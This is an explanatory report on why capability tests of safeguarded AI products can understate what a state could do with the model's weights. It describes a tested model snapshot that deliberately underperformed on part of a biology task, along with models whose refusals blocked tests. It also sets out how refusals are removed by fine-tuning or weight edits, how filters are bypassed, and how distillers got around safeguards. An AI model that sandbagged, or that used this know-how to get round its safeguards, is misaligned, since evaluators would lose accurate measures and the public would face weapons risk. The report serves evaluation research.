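# How testing safeguarded AI models can understate what a state could do with them

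## The tested model and the model a state could build

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or by breaking into computer networks. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, usually before a model's release, and use the results to decide who may use the model and under what protections. They often test the version that customers get, which declines dangerous requests and runs alongside separate software that monitors its inputs and outputs.

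A government that held the model itself, rather than an account with the company, could remove the safeguards, train the model on its own weapons work, connect it to secret archives and run it on a supercomputer for months. A low score for the safeguarded product is therefore weak evidence about what the government could do with the model.

### From weights to product

A large language model is essentially a file containing a long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that determine the model's behavior and capture what it has learned. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Because weights encode a model's core capabilities, RAND, a US research institute, has studied how to protect them from theft. Weights are also portable. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos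 National Laboratory with armed guards and locked briefcases holding the weights of the company's o3 model, according to a passage van der Weij quotes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Anyone with such a file and enough computers can run the model without its developer, and can change it.

After its first training, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means giving it a smaller round of training on chosen examples. Part of fine-tuning is refusal training, which rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. This changes the weights, but it mostly teaches the model when to decline, and the model tends to keep its knowledge. Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,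 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Filters are programs, separate from the weights, that read each request and each answer and block what looks dangerous.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model (whose weights the developer has published) or steals a closed one can leave out the filters. Refusals take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The result is a helpful-only model, which answers whatever its user asks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful.

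### Testing the product and testing the weights

Evaluators cannot test whether a model helps to build a real weapon by having someone build one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the usual alternative into four steps. The evaluator picks a measure of the harm, constructs a safer proxy task that resembles it, gets the model to do as well as possible on the proxy, and extrapolates from that result to the harm. The proxy may be a set of computer-marked exam questions, a task that the model carries out by itself with software tools, or a trial that compares people using the model with people using only an internet search. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has used all of these, along with sessions in which specialists probe the model by hand.

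A score on a proxy means little unless we know who would be using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder, the expertise, money, materials and facilities the actor can use to reach it. A model can add to the ladder, but an explanation of how uranium enrichment works, for instance, leaves a novice without centrifuges about as far from a bomb as before. An organisation that already has centrifuges is much closer, and the same explanation might provide what it still lacked.

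A test of the deployed product shows what a customer can get from the service despite its refusals and filters, which is the right thing to know before opening a chatbot to the public. A test of the weights has to show what someone could get by changing the model as well as by talking to it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests confined to inputs and outputs cannot show this for open-weight models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, goes further and argues that a capability claim applies only to one testing set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

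In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think evaluators are better than amateur attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities. They doubt this is true of nation-states, which have money and specialists that an evaluator might not match. They also point out that the upper limit of what a state could do is classified, so evaluators do not know what they would have to match.

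### What a state programme has to work with

A novice has a laptop, the public internet and perhaps a subscription. A lone expert also has deep knowledge of one field, and maybe access to a laboratory where colleagues would notice odd requests. A state weapons programme has specialists in every field it needs, laboratories where they can try things out, decades of classified records, machine-learning engineers, large computers and years to use them.

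The United States offers the best public picture of these resources. It is hardly a typical case, since it has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and its AI companies cooperate with its weapons laboratories. A state working towards a first weapon would have less of nearly everything. But the American case does show the kinds of things a programme can bring to a model:

- **Specialists.** About 15,000 scientists at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories were due to use OpenAI's models, The Decoder reported.
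- **Computing power.** Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs o3 on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year.
- **Records.** On that network, according to Vox, the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the agency in charge of the US nuclear arsenal, the National Nuclear Security Administration, announced a cloud service cleared for secret weapons data. NNSA (2026) expects it to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and to host AI work.
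- **Machine-learning staff.** Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have built a large model of their own to predict how materials fracture. They hope to follow it with a broader scientific model that learns from experiments and physics simulations instead of text and images.
- **Production and testing.** NNSA (2026) has also presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing in order to get from design to test flight faster and more cheaply.

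These resources reinforce one another when the aim is to improve a model. Specialists can write training examples and mark the model's answers. Laboratories can test which of two plausible answers is right when reading can't settle it, and the archives hold unpublished work, including failed attempts. Time may matter as much as any of these resources. An evaluator often has only a few weeks before a release, while a programme with a copy of the weights can work on them for years and use methods invented after the evaluator's report.

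OpenAI stays involved when Los Alamos uses its models. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* promises a selective review of the nuclear uses and consultation with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. A state with stolen or downloaded weights would get neither help nor supervision from the developer.

### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the evaluator looks for the score a model would reach if it were improved about as much as a motivated bad actor would improve it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says the purpose of elicitation is to avoid underestimating what people could do with a model.

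The elicitation gap is the amount by which the evaluator falls short. For a given model, task and actor:

*elicitation gap = best score the actor could reach with its resources − score the evaluator reported*

The gap between a model's reported score and what an actor could achieve with it depends on the actor as well as the model. Suppose an evaluator reports 30 out of 100 on some task. A novice who could get only 25 from the same model has a gap of −5, so the report overstates what that novice can do. A state that could reach 80 has a gap of 50. The gap also depends on the budget and the date. In *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one contributor would state the forecast as what a given model could probably do if a motivated actor spent $1 million on enhancing it in four years.

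*Frontier Lag* uses the term more loosely, for the difference that better elicitation makes to a model's results, which can be large. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the elicitation method affected results on some multi-step tasks much more than the model version did.

The tested model's score is known, but nobody outside a state's programme sees how well the state's version performs, and even the programme may not know how much further it could improve it. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, and it doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Companies have nonetheless begun to account for this gap in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose policy is to extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources of the actors it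 worries about. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point and asked what resources the developer had in mind. The size of the gap is undefined unless those resources are specified.

### One harmless task, four changes

The model a state could build differs from the tested product in four ways. The state removes the refusals, adds skill by training, adds knowledge from restricted data (documents that it holds and the evaluator cannot see), and improves performance with tools and run-time compute (computing power spent while the model works). Evaluators can see the effect of each change by using a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI planned an evaluation with such a stand-in, in which experts would carry out and troubleshoot a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks to see how much GPT-4o improved task completion and accuracy.

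For example, a food laboratory might measure vitamin C in orange juice. A technician drips iodine solution into the juice until the colour changes, and the volume of iodine used gives the amount of vitamin C. Sometimes the results are wrong, and the task is to find out why. A hypothetical test presents a model with 100 such faults and scores it by the number it diagnoses correctly. The scores that follow are invented.

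Suppose the developer's safeguards on the deployed product are crude and block nearly all laboratory troubleshooting, including questions about orange juice. The safeguards miss a few questions, and the model scores 10.

Removing the model's refusals raises its score to 45 without teaching it anything new. The model already contained the fact that iodine solution weakens with age, and it now gives that fact when asked.

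*Skill added by training.* Chemists write out many solved cases and fine-tune the model on them. The model learns good troubleshooting habits, such as asking what has changed since the last good result and checking the iodine against a known standard before suspecting the juice. The fine-tuned model reaches 55.

*Knowledge added from restricted data.* The laboratory's notebooks record that one glass burette has leaked at the tap since the spring. The model cannot work this out from general chemistry. Staff can train it on the notebooks or let it search them while it answers, which is called retrieval. With this knowledge, its score goes to 75. Casper and colleagues describe a real experiment in which retrieval filled a gap in a model's knowledge. The model was ignorant of biological threats but answered questions about them effectively once it had a document containing the answer.

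*Tools and run-time compute.* Engineers build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. The model scores 85 now that it can plot a month of readings, ask the technician to run a control sample, and try again when its first idea fails.

The last of these changes can add far more than the ten points in the invented example. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of exploiting one type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored 5% in the original evaluation. With the same weights and a new scaffold, it scored 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

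### Why the parts do not add up

The four changes, made in the order just given, add 35, 10, 20 and 10 points, for a total gap of 75. Each change's contribution depends on which others are already in place, so an evaluator could not find the gap by measuring each change separately and adding the results.

Giving the deployed product only the notebooks might raise its score from 10 to 12, since it would still decline most of the questions. Adding the training and the tools as well, while leaving the refusals intact, might raise it to 18. Removing the refusals would then add 67 points, compared with 35 if they were removed first. Other changes overlap. For example, a model that has memorized the notebooks gains little from being able to search them. Scores also can't exceed 100, so later changes have less room to raise them.

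One action can also belong to several parts at once. Training on secret reports adds knowledge and probably some skill. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning with innocent aims can bring out harmful behaviour that safety training had suppressed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) finds no clear way to tell whether a scaffold has revealed an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked.

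The Shapley value, the best-known method in game theory for dividing credit among parts that work together, averages each part's contribution over every possible order of adding them. For four changes, the evaluator would need scores for all 16 combinations. Half of those include the restricted data, so an evaluator without that data cannot run them. Adding up the effects of the changes it can measure individually may give a total that is far too low.

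A low score on the tested model shows that a state would gain little from it if the elicitation gap for that state is small, or if the evaluator can at least put a ceiling on the gap. A large gap does not show that the state would gain much, because the score measures the model, while the state's gain depends on what it had before. In the food laboratory, for example, the senior technician may already have known about the leaking burette. Barnett and Thiergart suspect that for models not far beyond human ability, a sophisticated actor might often find it easier to do the work directly than to invest in getting a model to do it. They expect that to change if models surpass human experts, or become cheap enough to automate work on a scale that no staff could manage.

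## How a state could obtain a capable model without its safeguards

Los Alamos got its copy of o3 from OpenAI. Cleared US government users can also work with Claude Gov, a set of models that the AI company Anthropic trains to refuse fewer national-security requests. These models run on classified clouds, and as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how people used them, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

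A state that no developer will supply can still steal a closed model's weights, download an open-weight model, or train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Each method gives the state something different, so evaluators need a different test for each to find out what the state could do.

### Stealing a closed model

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get its filters. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected users and sells Fable 5 to the public with extra filters. According to the pair's system card (the technical report published with a model), when a filter in Anthropic's apps detects a request for frontier biology research, a weaker model from the company's Opus line answers instead. A biology test of Fable 5 in those apps would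 therefore partly measure the Opus model, while a thief who copied the weights would have Mythos 5.

Anthropic has been unusually open about its chances of preventing such a theft. Its February risk report describes the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security around its more dangerous models. For example, employees need a colleague's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data make copying several terabytes slow and conspicuous. These measures should stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights, state programmes that single out Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic wrote that defending against the most capable states and insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

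RAND's 2024 study of model weight security ranks defences on five levels. The first should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal syndicates. The fourth should hold against leading states' routine operations, and the fifth against their top-priority ones. The states that Anthropic leaves out of scope fall under these last two levels.

The June system card went further than the February report. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It added that it did not believe such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Anthropic was assessing its own exposure, and a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of this kind.

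Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, still left state attackers out of scope, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company now added that no frontier developer could keep such attackers out, and it expected the problem to get worse for three reasons. Developers are renting computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. And as developers check customers' identities and make distillation harder, theft becomes more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

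A thief might also find a more capable model than the released ones. The August report disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", which Anthropic staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to find the root cause of problems from the company's own past work. Model 2 solved 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company also keeps a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its weapons tests, and a thief who took that version would need to do little work to remove refusals.

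Evaluators testing this route should therefore use the developer's most capable model, released or not. They should run it without refusals or filters, then improve it as a state would. Only the developer and the testers it gives access to can do this. Anthropic has done part of this by using the helpful-only version for its expert red-teaming and for trials of how much the model helps people plan chemical and biological attacks.

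Some people have used models without the filters and without access to the weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 workers at Anthropic's data vendors used its models with the biology filters off, because of an error that also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. The August report put the number of chats at 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic searched the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse, ai.rud.is reports. In a separate incident in April, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. A state could place an agent in a job like these. The agent could ask questions without the filters but could not retrain the model or run it in secret,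 so a test with the filters off and no fine-tuning would be a fair measure of what the agent could do with it.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Any state can download an open-weight model legally, and the developer cannot take it back or see what the state does with it. Evaluators can download the same file, so they can start from exactly what the state would have.

A state that uses an open-weight model gives up some capability, because the best closed models have stayed ahead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag, which covered hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed models that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well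 as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open model. A state that can check which attempts succeed might make up for some of the difference in skill by making many more.

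The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in July, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model on par with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in general ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. The individual scores vary much more than these averages suggest. An open model can nearly match the frontier at answering questions but be far behind at carrying out difficult work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

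The same unevenness appears in tests closer to military work. In September, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared Claude models with Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task was to work out where people lived from a week of their social media posts. Kimi K3's median error was 26.4 km and the best Claude model's was 20.1 km. Another was to write software that steers a simulated drone into a parked car. Claude Opus 5's software hit the car on 80% of launches and Kimi K3's on 15%. Anthropic regards the drone results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since they wrote the software without the internet, hardware tests or an engineer to correct their mistakes, all of which a state would have.

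SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Opus's hacking score therefore reflected its safeguards, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it was less capable at hacking than GLM-5.2.

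In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that CAISI had written to state a malicious purpose openly, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks without that framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Together, the two evaluations suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work could lead to, and a state's engineers would not need to mention a malicious purpose.

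These figures probably understate what a state could get from an open model. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for its capability tests but left every model's refusal training in place. To represent a state's version, testers would need to remove the refusals, fine-tune the model and give it better tools.

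The measurements also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as close to the US frontier in finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, had selected security partners evaluate the model. OpenAI and Anthropic instead limit their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, with no end date. A two-week delay gives defenders some warning but makes little difference to a weapons programme.

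There is some evidence that armed forces and defence agencies use models from companies that publish their weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably linked to China's People's Liberation Army, who asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person's movements. It also describes an IT operator who was using DeepSeek on data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Both used the companies' online services. Anthropic says it saw their requests because Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing them to its own model, Claude, which answered them. The cases therefore show demand for these models, but not what a military could do with a copy of Kimi or DeepSeek on its own computers.

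### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accused more companies and gave much larger numbers:

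| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
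| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

This is all Anthropic's account of its competitors. It says it traced the first campaigns through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from industry partners, and attributes all of them with high confidence. Researchers at Graphistry, an outside security company, have raised a similar suspicion. They suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

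The counts show how hard the companies tried, but they are weak evidence of how much capability the companies obtained. A copied model learns only from the answers the companies collect, and most of the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and general reasoning. If nobody asks the stronger model about a subject, the copy gains little of that model's specialised knowledge of it.

Refusals and filters can also limit what a state gets by distillation, though they offer almost no protection once it has the weights. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before the release of GLM-5.3, but the filters spoiled the results. The staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

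Much of a model's skill also lies in the reasoning that leads to an answer, and developers now hide part of that reasoning. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, and a second model paraphrases the comments Fable 5 makes between steps. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning other models on the transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, according to ai.rud.is. Some companies found ways to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic concedes that its defences are not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

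If Graphistry is right about GLM-5.2, CAISI's scores give a rough idea of how much capability copying carries over. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on the graduate science questions. On ExploitBench it scored 21.4%, a little over half the scores of its two supposed teacher models, Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and GPT-5.5 (40.7%). Z.ai's own training contributed to both results, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of copying.

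A partial copy can still be dangerous. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on abilities useful in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either, presumably because better reasoning helps in both fields. Distillation does not transfer Claude's safeguards. The new developer may add its own, as Z.ai evidently did to some extent, but a state that trained the copy itself could leave them out.

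Testing Claude would not show what a state could do with a distilled copy, since the copy is a different model with different strengths. If the copy's developer publishes the weights, as Z.ai does, evaluators can download and test it. If a state keeps the copy secret, the closest substitute is an experiment like Anthropic's, in which the evaluator trains another model on the kind of answers a distiller could collect and measures how much it improves. The result would depend heavily on the starting model, and the state might have a better one.

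### Whether a state would need to steal

To steal a frontier model and make good use of it, a state would need skilled hackers, machine-learning engineers and large computers. A state with all of these might well have a comparable model already, in which case the theft would add little. Even a state without one might gain little, because every state can now download a model a few months behind the frontier, and a ten-year weapons programme can usually wait a few months.

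How much a state would gain by stealing a model depends on the task. Going by CAISI's figures, a state that replaced GLM-5.2 with stolen Mythos Preview weights in July 2026 would have gained almost nothing on science questions but almost 36 points on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. A few months can also matter most in hacking, because defenders use that time to find and fix the same flaws. AISI warns that the recent lag between open and closed models may not last. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded, and it could not say whether open models would repeat them on the same schedule.

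The conduct that Anthropic describes also suggests that these states have something to gain. Companies content with their own models would be unlikely to set up thousands of false accounts to copy another company's. A state can also have good hackers without having a leading AI company. Anthropic reports that a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude to automate much of its hacking of Ukrainian and other European governments. The group may have chosen Claude for convenience, but it went to the trouble of using an American service that excludes Russia even though it had access to Chinese open models. Using stolen weights would also take far less computing power than training a comparable model, so theft could most help a state that has capable spies and engineers but too few chips.

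If a state has a comparable model of its own, evaluators can learn little about what that state can do from testing Claude or GPT, and they may have no way to test the state's model. Anthropic quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services.

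## Testing the model with its refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals is probably the easiest change a state could make to it, and the one evaluators can imitate most closely. Anthropic and OpenAI both make helpful-only versions of their models for such tests. These versions are good stand-ins for a state's modified model only if they are as capable as the released models and no longer refuse.

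### Refusals, filters and rerouting

Trained refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and so can filters that block requests or reroute them to a weaker model.

A tester may not know which of these produced a given result. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's apps reroute biology questions sent to Fable 5 to Opus, but its programming interface blocks the same questions by default and returns a code giving the reason. A tester counting correct answers would record Opus's score in the first case and zero in the second.

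The result also depends on when the test is run. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter in August 2026 cut the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Fable 5's score on a general biology test could therefore have jumped in August because of a change to the filter, which is a separate program from the model.

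Outside researchers have run into the same problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) used multi-step biology tasks to test 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it. The companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the models, and the models refused many of those. *BioTIER* (2026) put dangerous biology questions to 52 leading models and found that the share of questions answered varied by more than 90 percentage points between models. Because companies differ so much in how cautious they are, a ranking of their products by biology score would partly reflect that caution.

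Rerouting, filtering, identity checks and account bans all stop once someone other than the developer runs the model's weights. The refusals remain, but the new owner can remove them. Some developers also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. Such a model lacks the knowledge, so removing its refusals doesn't help until someone supplies what is missing.

### How refusals distort a score

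Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers, but refuses 60% of questions. Out of 100 questions it answers 40 and gets 28 right, so it scores 28%.

*measured score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions*

If further training raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, its measured score rises only from 28% to 32%. The refusals hide most of what the model could do and shrink a ten-point improvement to four points. An evaluator who fine-tuned this model on dangerous tasks without first removing its refusals might conclude that the training had hardly worked. An evaluator could also mistake fewer refusals for greater ability, because if the developer cut refusals from 60% to 50% and left accuracy at 70%, the score would rise to 35%.

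Refusals lower scores even more on long tasks, where one refusal can end the attempt. A model with a 10% chance of refusing at each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 35% of the time, even if it could do every step perfectly.

Evaluators can try to correct for refusals without removing them. They can leave out the refused questions, which gives 70% in the first example. This assumes the model would have done equally well on those questions, but they are probably closer to weapons work and may be harder. If it would have got only half of them right, its true score would be 58%. Evaluators can instead count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives 88%. The true score can't be higher than that, but this upper limit rises with the number of refusals, reaching 100% for a model that refuses everything.

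OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the second correction for four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The thresholds come from human experts' scores.

| Test | Score as measured | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
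| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The correction raises Astra's score above the threshold on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test. If Astra attempted each question once, it got 38 right and refused 16. Leaving out the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training rather than to new ability.

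The effect of refusals is easiest to see by comparing models of different sizes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and willingness separately in Meta's Llama 3 models. To measure knowledge, they asked harmless multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons and recorded the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. This gave them an answer even from a model that would have refused. To measure willingness, they asked openly dangerous questions and counted how many the model answered. They then multiplied the two numbers, as in the formula above.

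Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. But most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, which kept the combined score below 5% whatever the model's size. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the models answered up to 95% of the questions, and the combined score rose with size. Someone who tested only the safeguarded versions would have seen almost no sign that the larger models knew more.

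The combined score is a rough measure because it puts together a model's accuracy on one set of questions and its willingness to answer another. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the score will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

### Making a helpful-only model

A developer can make a helpful-only model by copying a model before refusal training and finishing the copy without that training. It can also train the refusals out of a model that already has them, as OpenAI did in the first stage of its experiment with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Either method can produce a model that is less capable than the released one.

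A copy taken early lacks the main model's later training. To keep the two equal, the developer would have to repeat that training on the copy, without the refusal examples, which takes time and computing power just before a release. There may also be no point before safety training at which to take the copy. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies models that get safety training during their first, general training. The earlier it began, the less often the models refused harmless requests. That gives developers a reason to start early, but a developer that did so would have no fully trained model without safety training.

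Training refusals away starts from the finished model with all its abilities, but the extra training can damage them. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model grade answers to harmless trivia questions before and after they removed the safeguards. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for larger models. A different technique, which edits the weights directly without training, caused almost no loss. Scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed with either technique, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed the damage.

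A state that removed a model's refusals could also make the model less capable, but it could try several methods and keep the best result. An evaluator who tests only one damaged helpful-only model may therefore underestimate what the state could do, even if that model never refuses. Evaluators can check for damage by giving the helpful-only model and the released model the same difficult but harmless tasks. If the helpful-only model does clearly worse, its scores on dangerous tasks are probably too low as well.

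### How little effort removal takes

All the published evidence suggests that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with little effort. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues released can do it on one server with eight AI chips, for models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They had to write separate code for the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used further training to almost eliminate refusals in four models, one each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although one variant lost its reasoning and much of its answer quality. Three of the four models were closed, and the researchers altered them through the companies' own fine-tuning services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless judges that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

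These experiments used models that are now old and had fairly ordinary refusal training. Some researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training, and strong protection of this kind might make refusals harder to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues cite later tests in which such protections proved brittle. Newer models do better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering), and OpenAI reports a large improvement in Astra. But resistance to users who can only type prompts is little evidence of resistance to someone who can change the model's weights.

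Removing a model's refusals would cost a weapons programme with its own machine-learning engineers almost nothing, so evaluators should assume that a state with the weights has a version that doesn't refuse.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic used two versions of Mythos 5 in its chemical and biological tests. It used a helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved during training with its safeguards trained away, for expert red-teaming, trials with human teams and the automated tests about known biological weapons. It ran the automated tests about designing new biological weapons on the final model because those tests rarely provoke refusals.

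The snapshot predated the final Mythos 5. Anthropic did not directly compare the two models' performance, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. It also noticed that the snapshot sometimes considered refusing biology tasks or doing them badly on purpose.

Anthropic had an older model, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and lack of effort. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only snapshot's tests on known biological weapons, and the rest came from the final model's tests in hacking and AI research. Nine transcripts scored high enough for a researcher to review. In six, the snapshot considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. In two, it deliberately held back on one part of a task, getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The ninth involved a programming shortcut. The snapshot's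 eight doubtful cases were about 0.5% of its 1,700 transcripts.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have had a significant effect on its conclusions, and gives three reasons:

- **The hesitation seldom changed the work.** The snapshot generally did what the testers asked, even when it expressed concern. This fits the transcripts, though Anthropic could not tell whether the two half-hearted attempts were any worse than usual. The grader was also looking for signs in the text, and would probably miss a model that did worse without showing it. (Deliberately hidden ability is a separate problem, which removing refusals does not solve.)
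- **The snapshot was open about the limits of its work.** Anthropic expects that an expert working with it would notice any reluctance and overcome it. That is plausible for red-teaming, but an automated test has no expert to push back.
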